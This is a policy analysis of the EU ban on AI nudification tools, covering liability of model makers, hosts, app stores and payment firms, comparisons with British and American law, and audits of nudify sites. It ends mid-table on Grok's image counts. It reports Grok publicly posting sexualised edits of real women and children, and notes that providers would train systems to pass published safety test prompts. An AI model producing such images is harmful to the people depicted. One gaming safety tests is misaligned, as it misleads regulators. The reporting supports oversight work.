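Negotiators agreed the final text on 7 May. It covers general systems but makes their legality depend on safeguards, and it disregards misuse that requires significant technical modification. That is close to what the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for in April. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) welcomed a ban but wanted it to spare legitimate uses. The German version (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) asks legislators to cover only systems without adequate protection, avoid overregulating open-source development, and require a consent query for depictions of real people. The legislators mention consent checks only for systems intended to make intimate material.

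AlgorithmWatch nevertheless joined a statement, published by Amnesty International, urging the EU to reject the whole package because it weakened other parts of the Act. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are severe. It objects that legislators added the bans to a file presented as technical simplification, although the Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. A slower review might have produced a clearer rule on consent and on models, but it would probably also have left nudification apps outside the Act for longer. EDRi's complaint gives no reason to think that the safeguards test itself is wrong.

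### Vague standards and lawful expression

Providers can fairly complain that the bans leave them unsure what is legal. Their legal position depends on words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "significant", and a large company that misjudges them risks 7% of its turnover. Providers of high-risk systems should eventually have technical standards to follow, but the standards bodies are not writing any for the bans. The European Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the bans took effect, and it is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Its existing guidelines on prohibited practices, which the new ones will complement, do not bind the courts.

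Some vagueness is hard to avoid. If the legislators had named particular filters in 2026, abusers would have found ways around them, and providers could have kept using the outdated filters lawfully. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as methods improve. The Commission could still reduce the uncertainty by publishing a common set of test prompts and a failure rate below which it would normally consider safeguards adequate. Providers would train their systems to pass any published prompts, so an authority would need to keep some prompts secret.

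The free-expression objection is that careful companies will block more than the law requires. The picture and request that a filter checks often don't show whether the person is real or has agreed. Because a provider risks a fine only if it blocks too little, its cheapest solution is to refuse all nudity. Sex educators and breast cancer charities would then lose a tool for making pictures that the ban allows.

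In recital 14, the legislators defend the bans as justified and proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They point out that the ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts consensual images, and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers whose systems have another purpose. They also invoke the rights of others. Sexual fakes can themselves suppress speech, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann describe a "silencing effect" on women that limits their participation in democratic life.

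This answer is convincing about the legal definition. A realistic nude of a named person, made without their consent, contributes little to public debate that a cartoon could not, and cartoons remain lawful. The answer is less convincing about what filters will do in practice. The legislators tell providers what they must prevent but do not require them to keep lawful nudity available. Point (bb) adds to the pressure to block too much, because a system that draws imaginary naked adults can also draw figures who look younger, and a nervous provider may block all such images. The Commission could count wrongful refusals in the same test that counts failures, and state in its guidelines that safeguards can be adequate without blocking every nude.

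## The case for duties on hosts, app stores and payment firms

The company behind a nudification site may be anonymous, and the Commission's guidelines on safeguards will probably have little effect on it. But it still needs other companies to register its domain name, deliver its pages, show its advertisements and collect its money. Those companies have offices and legal departments, and many have a European subsidiary that an authority can fine. A fifth view of responsibility is that they should therefore have duties of their own, even though they neither trained the model nor chose its purpose.

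Hosts, app stores and payment firms are also fewer than the services that rely on them. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found 181 websites that sexualise uploaded photographs of real people. About three-quarters of them relied on one of two companies to deliver their pages. An authority trying to identify every owner would run into hidden registrations and shell companies in several countries, whereas one delivery company could cut off a hundred sites in a day. ISD does not suggest that these companies know what the sites do. It warns that site operators can quickly move to another supplier, so several companies would have to act together.

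Some of these companies earn money from the abuse. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women. According to ISD's account of the investigation, the apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had brought in $117 million. Those totals include downloads and spending by people who used the apps for something harmless, but the stores normally take a share of sales whatever the apps are used for.

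### Agora's proposals

Shultz and colleagues make the fullest European case for this view in an October 2026 policy brief for Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. They argue that current EU rules take effect only after the harm is done, depend on victims to find and report the images, and impose the strictest duties only on the largest platforms. Most of the sites they examined were small, and many were registered or hosted outside the EU.

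The brief calls for due-diligence duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. Such a duty normally requires a company to find out who its customer is and what it sells, and to stop serving the customer if either is unacceptable. The brief suggests two legal routes. One is the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer-protection law. The other is liability for "failure to prevent" abuse, a form of liability British law already uses for other offences. The brief also asks regulators to act without waiting for a victim's complaint.

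The brief's proposal for search engines is easier to carry out. They would have to remove every result for a domain once authorities had seized it. They would not need to judge anybody's purpose, because an authority would already have done so. In late September 2026, Google searches for the names of ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from CFAKE, a site authorities had seized in June.

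The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) wants app stores, web hosts and advertising networks to drop tools whose "primary actual purpose is abuse", rather than rely on what the makers of face-swap apps say their products are for. Private companies would then have to compare what a provider writes about its tool with what customers do with it, which the AI Act's definition of intended purpose mostly avoids.

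### Hosts under the Digital Services Act

Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves the liability rules for intermediaries in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that hosts material for its customers is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. It loses this protection if it learns of the content and fails to remove or block it promptly. Article 6 does not itself create liability, so a victim or authority must still identify another law that the host has broken.

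Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars member states from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. A government therefore can't order a host to test every image app on its servers, although a court or authority can order the host to end a particular infringement. A host that chooses to check its customers does not lose its protection from liability just for doing so.

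Every host must also let people report illegal content. Under Article 16, a report counts as giving the host knowledge of that content if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The new ban on nudification systems has made such reports more useful, because the DSA treats an offer of an illegal product or service as illegal content. Previously, an app store could reply that a nudification app was lawful until somebody misused it. Since 2 December 2026, the download page for a prohibited app has probably been illegal content.

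But the companies that serve the most nudification sites often don't count as hosts under the DSA. Its recitals class domain registrars as "mere conduits" and content delivery networks, which keep temporary copies of web pages close to users, as caching services. Neither kind of company has to run the reporting procedure.

| Service | Usual class under the DSA | When it must act or risk liability |
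|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Mere conduit | When a court or authority orders it to |
| Content delivery network | Caching service | When it learns that the original has gone, or on an order |
| Web host or model-sharing site | Hosting service | When it learns of illegal content, for example from a report |
| App store | Online platform, a type of hosting service | As for a host, with extra duties to identify traders |
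| Payment firm | Outside the DSA | Under financial law |

Other EU laws partly fill the gaps. Anti-money-laundering rules require payment firms to identify their business customers and understand the purpose of the business relationship, so a card processor should already know roughly what a merchant sells. But the rules do not require the processor to refuse an otherwise lawful merchant. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive (NIS2) requires domain registrars to collect accurate contact details and give them to people with a legitimate reason to ask. This matters because the public register did not show the owners of 80% of the domains in ISD's sample.

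The DSA has stricter rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, which expressly include gender-based violence. AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes* concludes that they must take "proactive and effective measures" against the spread of nudifying tools. The DSA also requires them to give researchers access to public data. Apple and Google gave AlgorithmWatch data for its research on the tools, but X refused.

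The DSA's list of possible ways to reduce these risks includes labelling realistic fakes (Article 35(1)(k)), which suits nudification badly. Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high-stakes bet on taming deepfakes* describes this measure as part of a "transparency-first" approach to deepfakes that are deceptive but otherwise legal. A label helps voters who see a fake speech, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude of her, since they may already know it is fake.

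### App stores as distributors

An app store might also have duties under the AI Act as a distributor. The Act counts supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity as making it available, even if the system is free. A store that reviews an app, lists it, delivers the download and keeps part of the price is supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, in the ordinary meaning of those words.

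Under EU case law, whether the store can claim that it merely hosts the developer's app depends on what the store does. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses a host's protection if it plays an active role, for instance by promoting particular offers or improving how they appear. A store that recommends a face-swap app is therefore in a weaker position than one that only shows it to people who search for it by name.

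Winning this argument would have limited effect, because the Act's detailed duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, and a nudification app is not one. The new ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. "Placing on the market" means only the first supply in the EU, so it does not include a distributor passing on an app already on sale there.

Importers have duties. An importer is an EU company that places on the market a system carrying the name of a firm from outside the EU. One could argue that an app store's Irish subsidiary imports an undressing app when it delivers a Hong Kong developer's product to customers in France. This argument is a stretch, because the developer itself offers the app to Europeans through the store.

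Whether a model-sharing site offers an AI system depends on the page. Bare weights are not a system, but a page where visitors can edit an uploaded photograph offers one, and the site may also supply the computing power. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's rules already prohibit non-consensual sexual imagery. Such a rule shows that a company knows of the general risk, but it would lose a host's legal protection only if it knew about a particular illegal tool.

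Authorities can sometimes avoid these classifications. The 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, lets an authority facing a serious risk require a website to remove references to a product. If the website ignores the order, the authority can require service providers to restrict access to it. It may do so only when nothing else would work, but this is fairly easy to show when the owner is anonymous and abroad.

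Using this power takes staff. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Ireland matters more for the large platforms, since Google and Meta have their European headquarters there. Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

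### The Commission's questions to Apple, Google and Meta

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms itself, so it could act without waiting for national authorities. On 2 December 2026 it sent formal requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta under Article 67 of the DSA. Fines can reach 1% of a company's annual turnover for incorrect or misleading answers, and 6% for breaching the duties on systemic risk.

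The Commission asked whether the services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, and how they deal with related risks. It had announced no findings by 5 December. A request for information is an early step and does not open formal proceedings.

The Commission can check the companies' answers against their record. Apple and Google have both described measures against nudification apps in earlier risk assessments under the DSA, yet in March 2026 ISD found numerous such apps in both stores by searching for common terms. The same searches found none in June, after months of bad publicity, so the companies can evidently remove apps that advertise undressing when they want to. ISD adds that face-swap and clothes-changing apps whose descriptions don't mention undressing remain a problem.

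Search engines seem to have done less. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, reports that Google promised in 2024 to remove or bury links to nudification sites, and cites research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar that found Google was lagging. ISD's searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to the tools on the first page. When ISD asked six chatbots for a list of the same apps, all of them refused, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Google and Microsoft can therefore recognise the request, at least when it is made to a chatbot. Better search filters would still miss much of the traffic, because only a quarter of visits to the ten most popular sites came from unpaid search results, while more than half came from people who went straight to the address.

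Meta has a similar problem with advertising. ISD counted over 600 identical advertisements for one nudification tool on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta still carried advertisements for the platform behind one of the largest sites on the day the ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The DSA requires platforms to show who is behind an advertisement, but EDMO objects that advertisers can enter anything they like. EDMO wants platforms to accept advertisements only from verified businesses in the countries they target.

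### Britain's offence and failure-to-prevent liability

The United Kingdom now applies criminal law to the tools themselves. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, includes a section headed *Purported intimate image generators*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as such a generator. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for this use. A developer's terms of service therefore matter less than they do under the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, because a jury can look at the product itself.

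Accounts differ on when the offence takes effect. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026), published the day after the Act became law, described the tools as already illegal, but The Next Web later wrote that the UK planned to ban them by the end of the year. An Act can become law months before its offences start to apply, which may explain the difference. Police have had guidance since October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

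"Supplying" might cover an app store that lists an undressing app, but it does not describe well a firm that rents servers to an undressing site or processes its card payments, because the site's owner supplies the generator.

The Act has separate rules for platforms where images circulate. The amendment reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) requires platforms to have proportionate systems for taking down intimate images reported to them. They have 48 hours to do this, and UKTN adds that they must also remove copies of the same image. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) notes that technology executives face new liability risks. The EU has no such fixed deadline, but it is ahead of the UK on app stores. The UK's Online Safety Act does not require app stores to assess the risk of illegal content, and ISD wants the British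 government to close that gap.

The "failure to prevent" model that Shultz and colleagues recommend comes from British laws on corporate crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large organisations have faced a similar offence for fraud. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director knew about the bribe or fraud. Under a similar law on nudification, a card processor that served an undressing site would have to show that it had made sensible checks.

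The British model is hard to transfer because its offences concern employees, agents and others who act on the company's behalf. A nudification site acts for itself and is only a customer of its card processor, so the EU would be extending the idea to a much looser relationship. A duty on hosts to have procedures that detect unknown illegal customers would also come close to the general monitoring that the DSA forbids. The model suits payment firms best, because they are outside the DSA and already have to know their customers.

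### American laws and lawsuits

The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have also had to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Ding and Suresh (2025), writing before the bill became law, counted it among responses to the "downstream distribution" of such images. A nudification site that shows each picture only to the customer who ordered it may publish nothing, and the Act does not require the firms that host the site or process its payments to remove images.

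Some states have begun to target deepfake pornography tools and the companies that support them. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, allows lawsuits against companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service. It presumes that a company does so if the company receives evidence of what the service does and, 30 days later, is still providing support the service needs. A bill introduced in Minnesota in 2025 proposed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use of nudification technology. Companies are likely to defend themselves with Section 230, the federal rule that protects online services from most state claims over material that other people provide. Whether other states can copy California's law will depend on how much of it survives that defence.

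In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used older consumer law to sue the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. But ISD counted 181 such sites in March 2026, so others seem to have taken their place.

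In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising them on Meta's platforms. Suing one advertiser is slower than refusing the advertisements. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, written after the Grok scandal of early 2026, described the suit as under way and reported that such tools were still common on Meta's services.

American authorities have also seized domain names. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports federal seizures in June. Three months later, prosecutors in New York took over 12 sites that held sexual imagery of 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). These sites published finished pictures, but an authority could also seize the domain of a site that makes them, if the company managing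 the domain is within its jurisdiction.

### What a host can know about its customers

Hosts object that they can't inspect every customer's purpose. A firm that rents out graphics chips can see how busy the chips are but may have no right to look at the images customers make with them. A payment for 50 image credits looks the same to a card processor whether the customer wants a birthday card or a fake nude. Even a host that examined an app closely would struggle to judge whether the app's safeguards were adequate, because that depends on how often its filters fail and how well other companies' filters can perform.

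If such companies risked heavy fines for a wrong guess, they would drop anything that looked doubtful. The clothing shop with the swimwear tool might lose its card processor, and so might a surgeon who shows patients the likely result of an operation, because neither brings the processor enough money to justify a lawyer's time. Something similar may have happened under other parts of the Crime and Policing Act. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content because of new restrictions on pornography, and that performers fear for consensual material. The case is only a parallel, since those restrictions concern what pornography may show, but the same kind of company is making the same calculation.

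Much of this objection disappears if the duty starts only when a company receives a notice. The company then has to investigate only one customer, whom somebody else has already found. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026), a study found that Google was among five companies that dominated the infrastructure of 88 sites with AI-generated intimate images, and Google replied that it could not investigate without the domain names. Google was in effect asking for such notices. A law could require registrars and content delivery networks to accept them, as hosts already must, and to give a reasoned answer within a few days.

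Notices can be false. A competitor might report the swimwear tool, or a campaigner might report every app that can draw a naked body. The DSA requires hosts to give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms must also offer an appeal and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless complaints. Legislators could extend these protections to the other suppliers.

A service's advertising can trigger a duty even if no one has sent a notice. If a site's front page promises to undress any woman in a photograph, its purpose is clear to anyone who opens it. An app store reads an app's description before listing it, and an advertising network receives the text of every advertisement. These firms can refuse a customer that announces a prohibited purpose without seeing private pictures or judging its filters. Such refusals also match the part of the AI Act's ban that is based on purpose, and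 they leave the harder question of safeguards to an authority that has testers.

But some sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent, and a card processor could hardly be sure whether the box makes the service lawful. The Commission could state in its guidelines that the box does not, so that suppliers know how to respond to notices about such sites.

The duties should also be lighter for companies whose only remedy is drastic. An app store can remove one app and leave the developer's others in place, but a registrar can only switch off the whole domain, including any lawful pages and email addresses. It therefore makes sense for a registrar to wait for an order from a court or authority, unless the site openly sells abuse.

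## Can a regulator establish what an app is for?

An authority that wants a registrar to switch off a nudification site must first show that the site is illegal. If it relies on the site's purpose, it must prove that the provider meant the site to make intimate images of people who had not consented. To fine anyone, it must also find the provider. Supporters of the purpose test can argue that little remains to be proved when a website offers to undress people. Critics can answer that operators hide their names, call their products photo editors or ask customers to tick a box confirming consent, so the test fails against the people most determined to avoid it.

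### The Indicator audit

On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the news site Indicator published the most direct evidence so far, an examination of the ten most-visited nudification websites by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz. Agora, which published Shultz's October policy brief, took part in the research, and NewsIreland.EU reports that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned it. The Greens had campaigned for the ban, but a sceptic could easily repeat the main checks, which involved opening each site and uploading a picture.

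Nine of the ten sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy that morning. The sites offer to remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos, and many can also turn a photo into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses. The web traffic company Similarweb estimated that they had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

A year earlier, ten of the leading sites had received more than 10 million visits in a month, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The newer total is almost four times as high, though the two lists may cover different sites. Both counts predate the ban, so they can't show whether it has deterred anyone.

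The testers uploaded a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None of the ten sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament about the same research, gives the last figure as five.

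The sites' main legal precaution seems to be a checkbox or pop-up warning asking customers to confirm they have consent. According to the press release, nine of the ten sites mention consent only in their terms of use, usually with a tick box.

The sites also depend on well-known companies. All ten used Cloudflare, eight let customers log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. At least two sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label does not show which version they ran or whether somebody had adapted it. Either way, a site's operator cannot pass responsibility for the site to Alibaba. As Köver explains, anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model is liable for the modified system.

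### What the test photo cannot show

The ban on intimate material protects only identifiable people, so the free nudes in the audit, which showed no identifiable person, were lawful. The testers had little choice but to avoid identifiable people, because a journalist at work counts as a deployer, and a deployer who undresses a real person in a photo without consent breaks the ban on use, whatever the reason.

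An operator could therefore claim that its site treats real people differently. The Act requires AI image generators to mark their output, so a site could in principle detect the mark, accept images of imaginary people, and demand proof of consent for all other images. This defence is not very believable, because customers come to these sites with photographs of people they know, and a site that blocked those photographs would lose most of its business. But the testers saw only what the site sent to their browser, so the audit does not rule the defence out.

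One test picture also cannot show that a result is reproducible, and the safeguards ground requires reproducibility. The two sites that did nothing without payment might have made further checks after the customer paid, although the block was more likely a paywall than a safeguard.

Mantzarlis and Shultz write that it is unclear whether the sites can prevent the creation of non-consensual images. The Greens go further in their press release, stating that none of the tested sites has effective safeguards. That is probably true, but an authority defending a fine in court would need more evidence than the audit to prove it.

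### Plain purposes on the web

The missing proof matters less for sites that openly offer to undress people, because they state their purpose on the front page. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an earlier study for which researchers reviewed 85 websites by hand, says the sites sell this kind of abuse "as a service".

The operators have good commercial reasons to be open about what they sell. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, a report by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, finds that services selling non-consensual intimate images market themselves and make money in several of the same ways as legitimate online shops. They open accounts and buy advertisements on mainstream platforms, and many give new customers a few free pictures in return for an email address. An operator can hide its name, but to attract customers this way it has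 to tell them what it sells, and Article 3(12) makes its promotional statements evidence of the service's purpose.

Responsibility for advertising that appears elsewhere is less clear. Graphika found accounts or content promoting these services on nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and SoundCloud, often in networks of coordinated accounts. Between August 2025 and March 2026, it identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran such advertisements. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, found that a Google search immediately produced overview sites that discuss and promote nudification services. Links from other websites accounted for 16% of visits to the ten most popular sites that ISD studied.

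Only the provider's own statements count as evidence of intended purpose. If someone else advertises on their own page that a tool will undress anyone, the provider can disown the claim. An authority would then have to show a connection, for example that the provider paid for the advertisement or gave the page's owner a commission on sales. The authority does not need this proof when the same claim appears on the provider's own front page, but a case against an app with an innocent description may depend on it.

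### Disguised purposes in the app stores

App stores have rules against openly sexual tools, so developers have an incentive to describe such tools as something else. In November 2025, Offlimits found no apps in the Apple and Google stores that were specifically aimed at making nude material, and concluded that the stores' bans had apparently worked. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project found dozens of apps in each store that could digitally undress women.

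Both findings can be right, because Offlimits looked for apps aimed at making nudes and the Tech Transparency Project looked at what apps could do. The search terms or the country may also explain part of the difference. A store that removes apps based on their descriptions will tend to miss well-disguised ones, as ISD found with face-swap and clothes-changing apps. An authority that relied on descriptions would have the same problem.

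An investigator can also look for evidence of purpose in the app's advertisements, which may show uses that its store listing omits, and in its menus, which may include a "no outfit" option next to the swimwear. The best evidence may be the fixed instruction that a wrapper sends to the model with each photo. If pressing a button in a "photo editor" sends the model an instruction to remove the clothes, the developer plainly designed the app to do that. A strict reading of Article 3(12) would exclude the instruction, because it is neither advertising nor a manual and may not appear in the technical documentation. A court that inferred purpose from function, as the EU judges did with prescription software in *Snitem*, would probably accept it. But the instruction is often on the developer's server, where a tester cannot see it.

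An authority can base its case on missing safeguards rather than on the app's purpose. It then has to test the app, but does not have to prove what the developer intended.

| How the product presents itself | Main evidence an authority needs | Likely ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Website that offers to undress people | A dated copy of the page | Intended purpose |
| The same website with a consent checkbox | The page, and proof that nobody checks the answer | Intended purpose, or missing safeguards if that fails |
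| "Photo editor" whose advertisements promise undressing | The advertisements, and a link between them and the provider | Intended purpose |
| "Photo editor" with no such advertisements | Repeated tests that produce nudes | Missing safeguards |

Disguising an app's purpose makes a case slower and more expensive, but it should not change the result if the app undresses people in images on request and the authority can lawfully test it.

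### The consent checkbox

The second row of the table is the most disputed, because making consensual nudes is legal. An operator can argue that its site has a lawful purpose and that customers who falsely tick the consent box are misusing it. If the argument succeeded, any nudification site could avoid the purpose ground by adding that box to its upload page.

The argument should fail because a customer's tick is hardly the reliable proof of the depicted person's consent that recital 12 expects. A regulator must also weigh the checkbox against the rest of the site. If the front page invites customers to undress any woman in a photo, the checkbox contradicts the advertising, and nothing in how the site operates supports the checkbox.

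ISD found that only two of the 163 nudification sites that appeared to be accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026 had measures to verify that users were over 18. Checking a customer's age is easier than checking the consent of the person depicted, who never visits the site, so an operator that does not check age is unlikely to check consent.

Even if a court accepted the operator's account of its purpose, the site would still have to meet the safeguards test. Ticking the box falsely is a highly foreseeable misuse, and the box does nothing to prevent it. The checkbox should therefore not change the legal result, but it could delay it, because the authority might have to run tests where a copy of the front page would otherwise have been enough.

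### Which authority is responsible

National authorities are responsible for most of these cases. Each member state must designate a market surveillance authority for the Act, which supervises the nudification sites and apps available in that country.

Since July 2026, however, the Commission's AI Office has been solely responsible for systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and for systems built into very large online platforms or search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Grok belongs to both groups, because xAI developed both the model and the chatbot, and the chatbot is part of X. There are exceptions for some products and public-sector uses, but they hardly matter for nudification.

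National authorities are responsible for a site that runs Alibaba's Qwen, because one company made the model and another built the site. They are also responsible for an ordinary app in an app store, since a store that only lists an app has hardly integrated it. Responsibility for the site could shift if its operator had trained its own general-purpose model. An authority may therefore need to know which model the site runs before it can be sure it has jurisdiction, which is a problem when the operator is anonymous.

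Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works, and keep data. It can inspect business premises in the EU, and it can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that the company refuses to cooperate. It can act on its own initiative or on a complaint. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request, but must then wait up to four months to hear whether the Office will act, and in a case like Grok's, most of the harm could be done by then.

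The 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets national authorities demand technical information and access to software, and obtain products under a cover identity. An inspector could therefore open an account on a nudification site and buy credits. Premises and company records are harder to inspect if the operator has neither in the EU. In that case, login and payment companies may be more useful, because an operator that accepts cards or Google accounts has usually had to give one of them a name and bank account details.

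The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had named Belgium, Austria and Croatia as lacking a proper framework to enforce the ban when it began. Austria had still not designated an authority, sixteen months after the deadline of 2 August 2025. Belgium has set money aside and plans to give the main role to its postal and telecommunications regulator, but its parliament has not yet approved the necessary law and no vote is scheduled. Because the ban is in an EU regulation, it binds companies in all three countries, but it has little effect on a site operator that no local authority can investigate or fine. A German order to block a site in Germany does not stop people in Austria from using it.

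### The first days of the ban

A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament from the green, left, liberal and social democratic groups wrote to the Commission. According to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), they asked it to enforce the ban from the first day instead of waiting for complaints. They also wanted investigations into Meta and funding for victims.

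The Commission's first public step was to send formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta. Their answers may show how the tools reach customers but will not establish what any particular site is for.

Only one of the ten sites in the audit appeared to have gone offline. NewsIreland.EU describes it as governed by Estonian law but gives no reason for its disappearance. The operator may have closed it to avoid a fine, a supplier may have dropped it, or it may reappear under another name. Its declared connection to an EU country, where an authority could find its owner, suggests that the ban may have played a part, but one site is not enough to establish a pattern, and three days is too soon to judge the ban.

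Counting closed sites could also mislead. Indicator's earlier study found that platform moderation, lawsuits and regulation had shut down some nudification sites, but the trade as a whole adapted and survived. Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, had 1.98 million visits to its main domain in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average for the six months to May. Closing a large site would still help. The sites ISD counted had more than 40 million unique visitors a month in total, including 9 million to the largest. But an authority would have to check whether those visitors moved to a competitor. Shultz and colleagues want governments to measure success by how much abuse they prevent, not by the number of takedowns.

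### Server records and donated photographs

Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest two ways to check whether a site's safeguards work. Regulators could get full access to how the site processes uploaded images, or they could test it with real photographs donated for this purpose, with legal protection for the testers.

An inspector with access to the server could establish things that no outside test can, including what the fixed instruction says, which model the site uses, and whether any filter examines a photo before the model receives it. The logs would show how many uploads the site had refused. If a site had processed a million photographs and never asked for evidence of consent, its operator could hardly claim to have intended only consensual pictures. Independent researchers cannot get this information, because their right to data under the DSA does not extend to small sites.

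Server access works best against companies that an authority can find and threaten with penalties. A test with donated photographs would also work against an anonymous site. Adult volunteers would supply clothed pictures of themselves and consent to each edit the test requires. An inspector would then upload the pictures from an ordinary account, tick the consent box and offer no other evidence of consent. If the site returned realistic nudes of several volunteers on several days, the authority would have reproducible evidence that the site undresses identifiable people on the uploader's word alone.

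The volunteers' consent makes the test lawful, but it also lets the operator argue that the site produced no prohibited pictures. The authority could reply that the site had no information about the consent and would have treated any other photo the same way. The authority could also strengthen the test by having a volunteer report the fake image to the site and then uploading the same photo again. A provider must correct reported misuse, so a second nude image would be evidence of another failure.

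The volunteers would take a risk, because an operator could keep or publish their photographs and the nudes made from them. An authority would have to explain this before accepting a donation, and might prefer to ask for volunteers among its own staff. It should also use as few photographs as it can. The sites in the audit openly offer to remove people's clothes, so an authority could begin its cases against them with dated copies of their front pages. It could then save the donated photographs for apps that call themselves photo editors.

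## Which actor can prevent the abuse?

If responsibility should follow the power to prevent harm, assigning it requires evidence of who has that power. Supporters of duties on model makers argue that changing a model affects every product built on it. Developers of open-weight models can reply that they lose control once people download the weights. Among hosted models, which run only on a company's own servers, Grok is the best-documented case, because one corporate group made the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform where the pictures appeared. Evidence about downloadable models comes mostly from the sites where people share adapted versions.

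### Grok, a model with a single owner

Since March 2025, one holding company has owned both xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported this in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), after an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. SpaceX became the holding company's parent in February 2026.

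Users could reach Grok through a chatbot built into X, through a separate app and website, or by mentioning the @Grok account in a public conversation on X, where its replies were public by default. Grok's image tool first ran on another company's model, which xAI replaced with its own in December 2024. In July 2025 xAI introduced a better model, Grok Imagine, for all three routes. It preserved people's faces more faithfully when editing pictures. On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an edit button to images on X, including those other users had posted.

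Within days, users were asking Grok to edit real photos of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The account posted the results publicly, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls the group, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

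Most of the people in the pictures were probably not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found recognisable public figures in only 6% of Grok's images. Of the users who called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% did so under somebody else's post.

### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's public images were sexualised.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Result |
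|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
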